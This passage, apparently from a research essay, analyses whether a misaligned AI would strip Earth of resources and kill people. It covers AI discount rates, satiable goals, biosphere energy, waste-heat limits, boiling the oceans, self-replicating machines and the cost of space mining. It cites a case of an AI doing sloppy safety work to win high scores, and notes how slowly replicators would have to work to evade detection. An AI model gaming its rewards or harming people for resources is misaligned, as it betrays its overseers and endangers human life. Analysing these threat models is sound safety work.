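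Suppose that taking everything brings the AI 10 units of income this year and 1 in every later year, while a tax brings 6 every year. If the AI values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the tax is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 19. Taking everything becomes the better plan only if the AI values each year's income at less than about 44 per cent of the previous year's. Thompson thinks a digital mind with no natural lifespan would be patient enough to prefer the tax.

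The low figure for later years assumes that zinc production nearly stops without people, but in the cheapest-atoms argument the AI runs the mines itself. If its machines could get 8 a year from the same ground, taking everything would be worth 82, and a patient AI would do better to remove the people. So Thompson's result holds only if people are better than the AI's machines at turning Earth's resources into what the AI wants. Thompson replies that the AI's own effort may be worth more on other projects, which is true as long as that effort is scarce.

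In one of his cases, plenty elsewhere does give an AI a reason to leave people alone. If people produce only enough to live on, they have so little to steal that the AI would do better to use its energy, computing power and attention elsewhere. The AI with few machines in the numerical example is in this situation. But people's poverty protects only their zinc, because the land under their farms and the sunlight that falls on it are still worth taking once the AI has a machine to spare.

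### Could an AI be content with little?

In the numerical example, the only AI that spares Earth has finite needs, though they can be large. If each unit from space cost 2.5, an AI that needed a billion units and no more would take only two from Earth. If each cost 5, an AI that needed just three units would take all three from Earth, and people would die. An AI with modest needs is therefore safe only if Earth can spare all it needs, or if it can get the rest more cheaply elsewhere.

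Yudkowsky argues that developers would replace a contented AI that hid in the woods with only a solar panel, because it would be of no commercial use. This argument applies to an AI that does little, but it works less well for one that does a great deal for its customers while wanting little for itself. A company that sells cancer treatments needs an AI that will persist through years of failed experiments, but it has no use for one that keeps acquiring laboratories after the treatment works.

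Yudkowsky doubts that developers can build a persistent AI that doesn't also try to take every resource it can. He compares AIs to Stockfish, a chess program that plays for every pawn even when it is clearly winning. Programmers could make a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain, but it would not be simpler to build, and Stockfish plays for every pawn because of the same search that makes it good at chess. But Stockfish also stops when the game ends, and it doesn't try to affect any other game.

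Yudkowsky's technical argument suggests an answer. He argues that a goal covering an AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with an added limit on space, time and effort. Stockfish needs no added limit because its whole world is a single board. An AI with a picture of the entire solar system would need one, and training might not supply it. Whether training favours goals that are simple in this sense is an empirical question, and he offers no measurements.

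To test Yudkowsky's reply about successors, suppose that an AI accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping one small laboratory running. Building a much more ambitious AI to guard the laboratory might well meet that threshold, but so might buying a second generator. What the AI does then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds, it will probably buy the generator. It also has a reason to avoid building the ambitious successor, which might decide to use the laboratory for something else. A threshold therefore doesn't guarantee modesty, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that modest AIs would usually create immodest ones.

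*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, illustrates Yudkowsky's point about goals with a hundred parts by comparing an AI with a person. Some of a person's wants are easy to fill, such as oxygen, and others are not, such as making the world better. Because a person has both kinds, the person as a whole can always use more.

The addition is correct, but an insatiable want would keep the AI expanding only if more matter or energy serves that want, and if the marginal gain is greater than what the AI's other wants lose. Someone who would always like the world to be better still stops work in the evening, because another hour would mean less sleep. An AI doesn't need sleep, but further expansion might frustrate some other want, and a very weak insatiable want would be easy to outweigh. An AI with more wants is more likely to have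 an insatiable one, but also more likely to have another that conflicts with expansion.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving AIs some things they were not meant to want, if those things take little to provide. It reasons that refusing turns an AI that might have cooperated into an opponent. The proposal applies only if the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously and if giving it what it wants neither makes it less useful nor encourages larger ambitions. The main example is an AI that largely wants to help, but wants high scores so much that it does sloppy safety work to get them. If developers gave it the scores, it might concentrate on the work.

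This weakens the commercial reply, since a company could keep a useful AI whose unintended wants were small instead of replacing it. But the AI in that example cannot yet plausibly overpower its developers, and its wants might be larger if it could. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a friend who seems to have no ambition. Nobody has ever offered the friend control of the world, so his quiet life is poor evidence of whether he would accept it.

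## How much could an AI get out of Earth?

*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that even an AI whose goals concern only software would have uses for Earth's matter and energy, such as cooling its computers. Earth's resources include human bodies, other living things, rock, seawater, sunlight and things people have built, and these differ enormously in size.

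### Bodies and the biosphere

All human bodies together contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, or one part in nine thousand of the some 550 billion tonnes in all living things, according to a table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of “Greenness” and Relevance to “Fossil C”?*. The bodies weigh a few hundred million tonnes, most of it water. *The mother of all battles* cites an estimate that humanity produces roughly its own body weight in new buildings, roads and goods every week. An AI in control of the world's industry would therefore get about as much material from a week of production as from taking apart everyone alive, and the material would be concrete and steel rather than mostly water.

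Human bodies are a poor source of energy too. Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as its carbon (the conversion factor used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes through mapping the mass of US built structures*), and burning dry wood releases about 19 million joules per kilogram. By these figures, the bodies of everyone alive contain about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 20 seconds.

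The same calculation for all living things gives about 2 × 10²² joules. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

He remembered correctly, at least for land. The energy stored in living things on land averages about 140 million joules per square metre over 149 million square kilometres. A square metre receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight, or 17 million joules a day, so the living things on it hold about eight days' worth. Soares's paper with Benson-Tilsen uses a rounder figure of ten million joules a day, which gives 14 days.

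Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, also arrived at a ratio of ten. His estimate for the whole biosphere is about 10²³ joules, nearly five times the figure above, mostly because he assumed twice as much carbon and multiplied the wet weight of living things by the energy content of dry wood.

The ratio is much lower for the planet as a whole, because the oceans receive most of the sunlight but contain very little of the living matter. Earth intercepts as much solar energy in about 33 hours as the biosphere holds.

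Soares argues that this energy would still be worth having, because it could speed up an AI's thinking or its spacecraft and so let it reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. But the biosphere can be burned only once, and the value of that one-time gain depends on how large the AI's industry already is. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), so the biosphere could supply them for 33 years. An economy of self-replicating machines could double in size about once a year, according to an estimate presented in a podcast from the research organisation Forethought. If such an economy started at today's energy use, it would use as much energy as the biosphere could supply in about four and a half years, and after twelve doublings it would use that much every three days. A complete Dyson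 swarm would collect the same amount in about 55 millionths of a second.

So the biosphere would be most useful to an AI at the start. But the AI would then also have coal, oil and gas, which hold about thirty times as much energy and can be used with existing mines, pipelines and furnaces. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He considered it far more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate. The figures support him and suggest that an AI would more likely clear a forest for its land than for its wood.

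### Rock, fuel and sunlight

Rock is by far the largest supply of material. By Freitas's figures, the top kilometre of crust beneath the land weighs about 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about 360,000 times the dry mass of all living things. Nearly half of the crust is oxygen, 28 per cent is silicon and 8 per cent is aluminium. Carbon makes up only 0.03 per cent, compared with 23 per cent of a human body, so Freitas describes living matter as a valuable ore for machines built of carbon. But limestone and similar rocks contain about 18,000 times as much carbon as the biosphere. Extracting carbon from limestone takes energy, whereas wood supplies both carbon and energy.

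An AI would not have to dig very deep to cover all of Earth's land with solar panels. A glass panel weighs about ten kilograms per square metre, so the panels would weigh as much as a layer of rock four millimetres thick over the same area. That is somewhat more than the weight of everything people have built. Some ingredients, such as silver, might run short, but an AI could look for substitutes, and the Forethought podcast concludes that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to growth.

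The word "atoms" is therefore a little misleading. Earth has more than enough atoms for any industry that could fit on its surface. The surface would run out before the atoms do, because sunlight has to come in through it and heat has to leave through it. People also need the surface for living and growing food.

Most rock contains little usable energy. Heat flowing from Earth's interior averages 0.05 watts per square metre, or about 2.6 × 10¹³ watts for the whole planet, which is only slightly more than people already use. Seawater contains far more energy in the form of deuterium, a heavy kind of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn if engineers got them to work. The table compares the main energy stores. The fuel figures come from Nachtrieb and Smith, and the uranium figure assumes today's reactors, which use only a small part of the metal.

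| Store | Energy in joules | Would last at today's energy use | Time in which Earth absorbs as much sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 32 hours | 20 seconds |
| Uranium | 6 × 10²¹ | 9 years | 13 hours |
| All living things | 2 × 10²² | 33 years | 2 days |
| Coal, oil and gas | 6 × 10²³ | 1,000 years | 2 months |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 25 billion years | 4 million years |

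Unlike these stores, sunlight keeps coming, but only a fixed amount arrives each second. Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts and reflects about 30 per cent of that. Panels that covered all the land and turned a fifth of the light into electricity would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times today's energy use. An industry that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would need that much after about eight years, and the panels would leave people no farmland.

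### What people have built

The factories, power stations and data centres that already exist are worth more to an AI than their mass suggests, because they save time. An AI that started with a one-gigawatt power station would have to double its power supply about 14 times to match the 2 × 10¹³ watts that people use today. An AI that took over the existing energy system could skip that growth.

But people designed nearly all of this equipment for human operators. An AI without enough robots would need people to run the equipment, so it would have a practical reason to keep them alive. Once its robots could do the work, that reason would disappear. The AI would also depend less on the old equipment as its own industry grew. After its capacity had doubled seven times, everything people had built would account for less than one per cent of the total.

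### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and this limits how much energy an AI could use on the planet, however much fuel it had.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 238 watts per square metre of its surface, and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). A surface at 255 kelvins (−18°C) radiates 238 watts per square metre. Earth's surface is warmer, at about 288 kelvins (15°C), because greenhouse gases send some of its radiation back down.

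Suppose machines add heat equal to a fraction *f* of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The planet then warms until it radiates 1 + *f* times as much as before. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface temperature rises from 288 kelvins to 288 × (1 + *f*)^¼ kelvins. Balbi and Lingam (2024) derive an equivalent formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how growing energy use might affect life on Earth-like planets.

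| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1.2 × 10¹⁵ W) | 6 | 0.7°C | about 2°C |
| 10% (1.2 × 10¹⁶ W) | 9 | 7°C | about 18°C, possibly much more |
| 100% (1.2 × 10¹⁷ W) | 12 to 13 | 54°C | the oceans eventually boil away |

Feedbacks are changes in the climate that amplify the initial warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The estimates in the last column are based on the warming expected from carbon dioxide. Doubling its concentration adds nearly 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate of the eventual warming is 3°C, about two and a half times what the simple formula gives for the same heat.

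That multiplier comes from the present climate, and it becomes less reliable as the planet gets hotter. It eventually fails, because a hot atmosphere full of water vapour cannot radiate more than about 300 watts per square metre into space. Earth already has to radiate 238 to balance the sunlight it absorbs. If machines added another 60 or so, about a quarter of that, the planet could no longer shed heat as fast as it gained it, and it would keep warming until the oceans had evaporated.

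Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of the heat that industry might release in the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming, and the simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54°C. This suggests that the formula underestimates the warming but has the right order of magnitude. The test is limited, though, because it covers only two regions and a small amount of heat.

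Some estimates suggest that a rapid rise of about 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for people and many other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet might start losing its water to space. Without climate feedbacks, it would take ten doublings of today's energy use to cause 12°C of warming. If feedbacks made the warming two and a half times as strong, it would take just under nine. Uncertainty about the climate therefore changes the timing by only a doubling or two.

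These are all temperatures that Earth would eventually reach. The sea delays the warming because water takes a lot of heat to warm up. If machines released 10 per cent of the absorbed sunlight as heat and all of it went into the top hundred metres of the ocean, that layer would take almost three years to warm by 7°C. An industry that doubled every year would be seven times larger by then. Fast growth could therefore raise heat output to a level that would eventually be lethal before the full warming arrived, and the industry would have to shrink quickly to prevent the rest.

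### How different energy sources add heat

The table's figures apply to heat from sources that would otherwise not have warmed Earth's surface, such as fusion, fission and fossil fuels. A typical nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each joule of electricity it supplies adds about three joules of heat to the planet. Power beamed down from collectors in orbit also adds heat, because they catch sunlight that would have missed Earth. It adds less heat per joule delivered than nuclear power does, since the losses in making the electricity occur in space.

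Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel adds 0.3 joules of heat for every joule it absorbs. But they treat all the absorbed light as usable energy, and real panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity, so a panel adds about 1.5 joules of heat per joule of electricity, half as much as a nuclear station. The figure would be higher over bright desert and close to zero over dark forest or sea.

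Even if an AI covered the whole planet with black panels, the warming would have a limit. Earth would absorb all the sunlight it intercepts instead of 70 per cent, which would warm it by about 27°C, ignoring feedbacks. The panels would supply about a thousand times today's energy use, or ten doublings. Further growth on Earth would require nuclear energy or power from space, and both would add heat with no such limit. People would not survive to that point, because the panels would already have replaced farmland and forests and shaded the sea.

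An AI could also try to raise the limit on machine heat by cooling Earth in other ways. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999) considers giant sunshades and the removal of greenhouse gases, and concludes that such schemes cannot get around the limit, but it assumes that the present ecology has to survive. By its figures, an airless Earth inside a perfect mirror, with no sunlight reaching it, could release 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of machine heat at today's average temperature, about 10,000 times what people use now. Plants could not survive this, though an indifferent AI might accept it. The AI would gain less than one doubling beyond the last row of the table.

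### Boiling the oceans for cooling

The If Anyone Builds It page *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives the oceans as one reason an AI might use up Earth, since it could boil them off to cool its computers. The page doesn't calculate how much energy this would take, but it is simple to estimate. The oceans weigh 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms and are mostly at about 4°C. Heating a kilogram of water from there to 100°C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling off all the water would therefore take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

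| Power going into the water | Time to boil the oceans |
|---|---|
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs (1.2 × 10¹⁷ W) | 950 years |
| Ten times as much | 95 years |
| A thousand times as much | 11 months |
| The Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) | 9 seconds |

These times assume that no heat escapes into space. They don't apply at today's energy use, because Earth radiates the extra heat away with hardly any warming.

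An AI with fusion reactors would have plenty of fuel for this, since the deuterium in the sea holds enough energy to boil the sea more than 4,000 times. If its industry had reached the last row of the heat table and kept doubling every year, the oceans could absorb its heat for about nine more years. So an AI could physically use the oceans this way.

Boiling an ocean would store heat only temporarily, because steam that stays in the atmosphere releases the heat again when it condenses. It would also leave the AI on a planet wrapped in hot steam. To get rid of the heat permanently, the AI would have to throw the steam off the planet, which takes over twenty times as much energy as boiling it. The energy figure for boiling is only approximate, because the steam would press down on the remaining water and raise its boiling point.

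Whether an AI would want those nine years depends on how soon it could expand elsewhere. It would want them only if it were growing faster than its industry in space could absorb, or were in a great hurry. The answer hardly matters for people, because machines producing enough heat to boil the oceans within a thousand years would have passed the level that causes 12°C of warming several doublings earlier.

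### Machines that copy themselves

An AI with very fast self-copying machines would reach the same limit even sooner. Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated in *Nanomedicine* that machines could release about 10¹⁵ watts, or 50 times today's energy use, before they seriously disturbed the climate. The microscopic robots he described produce so much heat for their size that only about 100 million tonnes of them could run at once, which is less than half the combined weight of all human bodies.

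His 2000 paper examines a more extreme case, in which such robots consume the biosphere to make copies of themselves. If heat were no obstacle, a single robot that copied itself every 100 seconds could produce enough copies to convert all living matter in about two hours. Robots spreading at the speed of the wind would take about a month to cover the world from a single starting point, but less than an hour from a million well-spaced ones.

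Heat slows the process much more. Freitas assumes that the robots release about 100 million joules for each kilogram they build. To keep Earth's average temperature below 27°C, they must start slowing down once they have converted only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. From then on, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. To limit warming to about 4°C, they must take about 20 months over the last doubling.

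Freitas estimates that the whole conversion would take 20 months, but by his formula the earlier slowed doublings would add about another 20. More recent estimates put the carbon in the biosphere at half his figure, which halves all these times. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 20 months still works as a rough estimate.

Freitas was interested in defence, so he used the 4°C limit to estimate how slowly the robots would have to work to avoid early detection. He concluded that watchful authorities would have time to respond. An AI that people cannot stop does not need to hide, so it could let the planet heat up until its machines or their raw material stopped working. In Freitas's table, robots that let the temperature rise to the boiling point of water could finish the last doubling in about 12 days. His model treats Earth as if all of it warmed together, but the robots would be working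 in plants and soil, and most of their heat would stay there instead of reaching the deep ocean.

His result depends on how efficient the machines are. If they released a thousand times less heat per kilogram, which Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, thought possible in principle, the 12 days would shrink to about 17 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Unless one exists, it is implausible that machines could consume the biosphere in hours or days without overheating it first.

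### How soon Earth fills up

Industry on Earth could not keep doubling for long, because the planet can shed only so much heat. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, then in 12 to 13 years machines would produce heat as fast as Earth absorbs it from the Sun. An AI might tolerate a much hotter surface than people can, but this would not gain it much time. Even if it removed the atmosphere and let the ground glow red at 1,000 kelvins (about 730°C), Earth would radiate less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. Energy use would reach that level after about 20 doublings, or 20 years at the same rate.

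Growth at familiar rates takes much longer to reach the limit. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by 1 per cent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at AI's recent growth rate of 15 per cent a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100°C, which they call the Kelvin limit, in 67 years, according to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper.

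Their calculation starts from 255 kelvins, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. With the actual 288 kelvins, it gives 62 years. They also apply the 15 per cent growth rate to all the energy people use, although AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's consumption grew at that rate, the limit would come about forty years later. They leave out climate feedbacks, which would make it come sooner. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry had to move into space, but the basic physics does not depend on that.

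As the blog post notes, people would die well before the surface reached 100°C. If total energy use grew by 15 per cent a year from today's level, the heat would be enough to warm Earth by 12°C after about 47 years, even without feedbacks.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu judge it very unlikely that physical limits could prevent very rapid economic growth this century, because the limits are too far away. They are probably right about the early years of growth, since nothing in the heat balance stops an economy from becoming hundreds of times larger. But the limit that matters for people is much lower. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 16 years, and the level that would cause 12°C of warming about 11 years after that.

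The heat limit gives an AI a strong reason to move its industry into space. *Prediction*, a forum post, argues that any uncontrollable AI will turn Earth into a giant computer whose heat makes life nearly impossible. A commenter replied that a sphere is the worst shape for losing heat, because it has the least surface for its volume, and that putting the computers in orbit around the Sun would make more sense. Running the machines on Earth's internal heat instead of sunlight, as the author suggested, would not help, because they would still have to radiate that heat after using it, and drawing it out faster than it naturally flows would warm the surface further. The author also gave a better answer, that a computer on Earth could be a step on the way to something larger.

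Machines could make much of Earth uninhabitable after industry had doubled about nine or ten times, but they would not fill the planet until at least the thirteenth doubling, when their heat would match the heat Earth receives from the Sun. An AI that moved into space only when it ran out of room on Earth would move too late to save anyone. If it stopped expanding on Earth after six doublings, its industry would be sixty times the size of today's, and the added heat would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C. People could survive alongside it if it left them enough land, clean air and sunlight.

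## Is material cheaper to get on Earth or in space?

How early an AI would move its industry off Earth depends partly on premise 4, the claim that Earth's material and energy are at first cheaper to get than any elsewhere. The cost of a usable kilogram of metal covers finding and digging up the ore, refining it, transporting it, building the machines that do this work, and waiting for the result.

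Ore is easier to find and dig up on Earth. Geologists have mapped the ores, and gravity holds an excavator against the ground, whereas on a small asteroid it would push itself off. Astronomers know what most asteroids are made of only from the light the asteroids reflect. *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (Tolley, 2017) describes a start-up, SpaceFab, whose mining craft would have had to prospect on arrival because existing information does not show where the better ore is.

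Earth and space differ less on refining. On Earth, iron comes combined with oxygen, and turning a kilogram of it into steel takes roughly 20 million joules (MJ). Some asteroids contain iron and nickel that are already metallic, which SpaceFab planned to collect with magnets and melt. The Moon's metals are bound in oxides, as most of Earth's are, and a refinery there would have no air, rivers or coal.

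The largest differences between getting material on Earth and in space are in transport, machines and waiting time. A ship can deliver ore from Australia within weeks for a few tens of dollars a tonne. Earth also already has mines and smelters, while space has none.

### The energy needed to leave

Escape energy is the least energy needed to lift one kilogram out of a body's gravity for good. It equals the kinetic energy of a kilogram moving at escape speed, the lowest speed at which an object can coast away without falling back. A kilogram moving at *v* metres per second has ½*v*² joules of kinetic energy. Earth's escape speed is about 11,200 metres per second, so its escape energy is about 63 MJ.

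| Body | Escape speed | Escape energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 MJ |
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9 MJ |
| The Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 MJ |
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 0.5 km/s | 0.13 MJ |
| An asteroid one kilometre across | about 0.6 m/s | about 0.2 joules |

The last figure is about the energy it takes to lift an apple 20 centimetres. Escaping Earth's gravity takes far more, but in principle it takes only about a quarter more energy than smelting the metal in the first place, which uses about 50 MJ of electricity per kilogram of aluminium. A factory pays a dollar or two for that much electricity.

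Rockets use far more than the minimum energy, because they burn most of their fuel to lift the rest. Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry about 100 tonnes into low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. That is about 500 MJ per kilogram of cargo, or ten times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium.

Even this is a small amount of energy for a machine that produces power. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) puts the mass of SpaceX's third-generation Starlink satellite at 2,000 kilograms and the output of its panels at 100 kilowatts, or 50 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the satellite would take about four months to collect as much energy as its launch used.

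So energy is not the main barrier to leaving Earth. Launching a kilogram to low orbit costs roughly $1,500, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a 2026 report on whether companies could run AI computers there. Most of that pays for rockets, which companies still partly throw away, and for the people who build, check and fly them. Reusing rockets more would lower the cost. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a 2025 paper by Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, estimates that launching would cost SpaceX about $60 a kilogram if it used each part of Starship ten times, and about $15 if it used each part a hundred times.

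### Why an asteroid can be easier to reach than the Moon

A spacecraft coasts most of the way to its destination, so distance is a poor measure of how hard a place is to reach. The usual measure is delta-v, the total change in speed the trip requires. The fuel needed rises steeply with delta-v. For each kilogram that arrives, the number of kilograms that must start out is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of the delta-v divided by the speed of the engine's exhaust.

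Going from low Earth orbit to the surface of the Moon takes a total change in speed, or delta-v, of about 6 kilometres per second. A good hydrogen engine has an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so nearly four kilograms must start out for each one that lands. The easiest near-Earth asteroids take about 4 kilometres per second, or 2.4 kilograms for each one that arrives. The Moon takes more, although it is much closer, because its gravity speeds up the craft and it has no air to slow it down, so the engines have to do all the braking. Near an asteroid, the craft only has to match the asteroid's speed. The difference is proportionally larger on the way back, because leaving the Moon takes over 2 kilometres per second and leaving a well-placed asteroid can take less than one.

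The table of escape energies can mislead because it leaves out the energy needed to reach each body. Lifting rock off Ceres takes little energy, but Ceres is hard to get to, since a craft has to climb away from the Sun and then match Ceres's orbit. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) puts the delta-v for this trip at 9.5 kilometres per second for a fleet built on the Moon. More than eight kilograms would have to set out for each kilogram that arrived.

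Asteroids are easiest to reach when their orbits resemble Earth's, but that similarity also means many years pass between close approaches. An asteroid that takes 1.1 years to orbit the Sun comes close to Earth only once every 11 years. Even a well-timed trip can take years. NASA's OSIRIS-REx took about two years to reach the asteroid Bennu and seven to bring a sample home.

For a fast-growing AI, the biggest drawback of getting material from space would be the delay. If industry on Earth doubles every year, a tonne of machines that spends two years travelling could have grown to four tonnes by staying. The Moon is only a few days away, so an AI in a hurry might well start there, even though landing takes more fuel.

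### A tonne of metal in two places

Suppose a company can get a tonne of iron or steel from a mine on Earth or from an asteroid. The tonne from Earth costs roughly $700. To mine the asteroid, the company uses a one-tonne craft, the size SpaceFab was aiming for. Building the craft and sending it on from low orbit costs $13.5 million, and launching it to low orbit costs another $1.5 million at today's price. The craft delivers 100 tonnes of metal before it wears out, so each tonne costs $150,000.

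| Where the company uses the metal | A tonne from Earth | A tonne from the asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth | $700 | $150,000 |
| In low orbit, with launches at $1,500 a kilogram | about $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| In low orbit, with launches at $100 a kilogram | about $101,000 | $136,000 |

The cheapest source of metal depends on where the metal will be used. For use on Earth, metal from the asteroid costs more than 200 times as much as metal mined here, and the craft would have to deliver over 21,000 tonnes to break even. For use in orbit, the asteroid metal costs a tenth as much, because metal from Earth has to be launched by rocket.

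The last row shows that cheap launches help the mine on Earth more than the mine in space, because every tonne from Earth needs a launch, while the asteroid miner needs only one launch for 100 tonnes. Tolley also notes that iron in space is valuable mainly because it is expensive to launch, so better rockets could make it cheaper to send raw materials up from Earth than to mine them in space, at least for use near Earth.

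The example understates the cost of asteroid metal. It ignores the propellant needed to bring the metal back and the heat shield needed to land it. The $15 million price for the craft is also very optimistic, since OSIRIS-REx, a craft of about the same size, cost about $800 million before launch. Changing these figures would move the break-even points, but asteroid metal would still have to compete with a price of $700 for use on Earth and $1.5 million for use in orbit.

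Farther from Earth, the advantage shifts permanently to material from space. An AI building machines in the asteroid belt would have little reason to bring in iron from Earth. Premise 4 is therefore true for anything the AI builds on Earth but false for most of what it builds far away, provided it already has working mines and factories there.

### The first factory

The first mines and factories in space have to come from Earth. A factory that could build a complete copy of itself would need to be sent only once, but it would be heavy. A 1980 NASA summer study described one weighing 100 tonnes. The hardest parts to make are computer chips, which need large and delicate machinery.

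In a study first published in 2013, Metzger and three colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with a set of machines that would be smaller and lighter than a self-copying factory, but unable to copy itself. These machines would use lunar soil to build a cruder set, which the researchers compare to the technology of the 1700s. Each generation would improve on the last until the machines could make everything they needed on the Moon. Earth would supply the electronics until then.

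The starting set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers, a machine that makes solar cells, and three robots that assemble the parts. Every hour it turns 20 kilograms of soil into four kilograms of parts, using about 64 kilowatts. That comes to 58 MJ per kilogram of parts, so making things on the Moon would take about as much electricity per kilogram as smelting aluminium on Earth.

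In the slower of the paper's two main scenarios, landing 12 tonnes over about 20 years produces an industry with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster one, landing 41 tonnes produces up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. After that, the industry would need nothing more from Earth. It could send 72 tonnes of machines to the asteroid belt, where, by the paper's estimate, the industry might triple every year and overtake the energy use of the United States in about 11 years.

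The model is a spreadsheet, and its authors call it very rough. Its results are sensitive to a few assumptions:

- The faster scenario needs printers that make half a kilogram of parts an hour. Those on sale at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms, and at that speed each generation could take ten years instead of two.
- The solar panels work 70 per cent of the time, which is possible only near the Moon's poles. At 40 per cent, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.
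- Robots that assemble parts three times more slowly would raise the mass sent from Earth to about 83 tonnes, or add six to eight years.
- Operators on Earth steer the early robots, but by the end the robots have to learn from experience. The authors expected robots with that ability by about 2030.

They estimated that four kilograms must reach low orbit for each one that lands, and that launching enough to land the 12 tonnes would cost about half a billion dollars. At today's $1,500 a kilogram, it would cost about $72 million. But they did not estimate the cost of developing the machines or paying the operators, which is probably much larger. Nobody has yet landed a starting set of machines, but a later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), calls it highly desirable to build the industry alongside a lunar outpost. It estimates that building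 the outpost and developing the hardware would together cost less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

A superintelligence would remove the worst of these uncertainties, since it could design the machines and run them without paying workers. For some years it would still depend on Earth's industry for rockets, and for chips until it had built its own factories. But it would need little of Earth's material to get started in space, and would have no reason to dig up a continent for that purpose. Landing 41 tonnes on the Moon requires putting about 164 tonnes in low orbit, which takes two flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes.

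### Launches and asteroid samples so far

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at about $74 million, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, or about $3,400 a kilogram when the rocket is full. SpaceX's public target for Starship is $100 a kilogram. Google's engineers are more cautious. They find that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20 per cent each time the total mass launched doubled. If that trend continues and Starship flies around 180 times a year, the price will reach $200 a kilogram by about 2035. With 70 per cent fewer flights, it would be about $300.

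Mining has made much less progress. Three missions have brought material back from asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa returned less than a milligram in 2010, its successor Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams in 2020, and OSIRIS-REx returned 120 grams at a cost of more than $8 million a gram. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of mining, but the three samples show how little practice anyone has had at digging on an asteroid.

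### Computers in orbit

Computing is the first heavy industry that companies seriously plan to move off Earth. It suits space unusually well because satellites can send its product, data, back to Earth without a heat shield. According to Forethought, SpaceX has applied to the American authorities for up to a million data-centre satellites, the start-up Starcloud for 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying Google's AI chips in close formation, and an example cluster has 81 satellites and is two kilometres across. A Chinese group already has 12 computing satellites in orbit and has run a language model on them.

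Solar power in orbit is attractive because the steadier sunlight lets a panel produce three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Forethought calculates that it would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth if launching cost about $250 a kilogram, and be cheaper than every present source on Earth at about $50. With light, well-designed radiators, cooling would account for 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost, which is less than people often assume.

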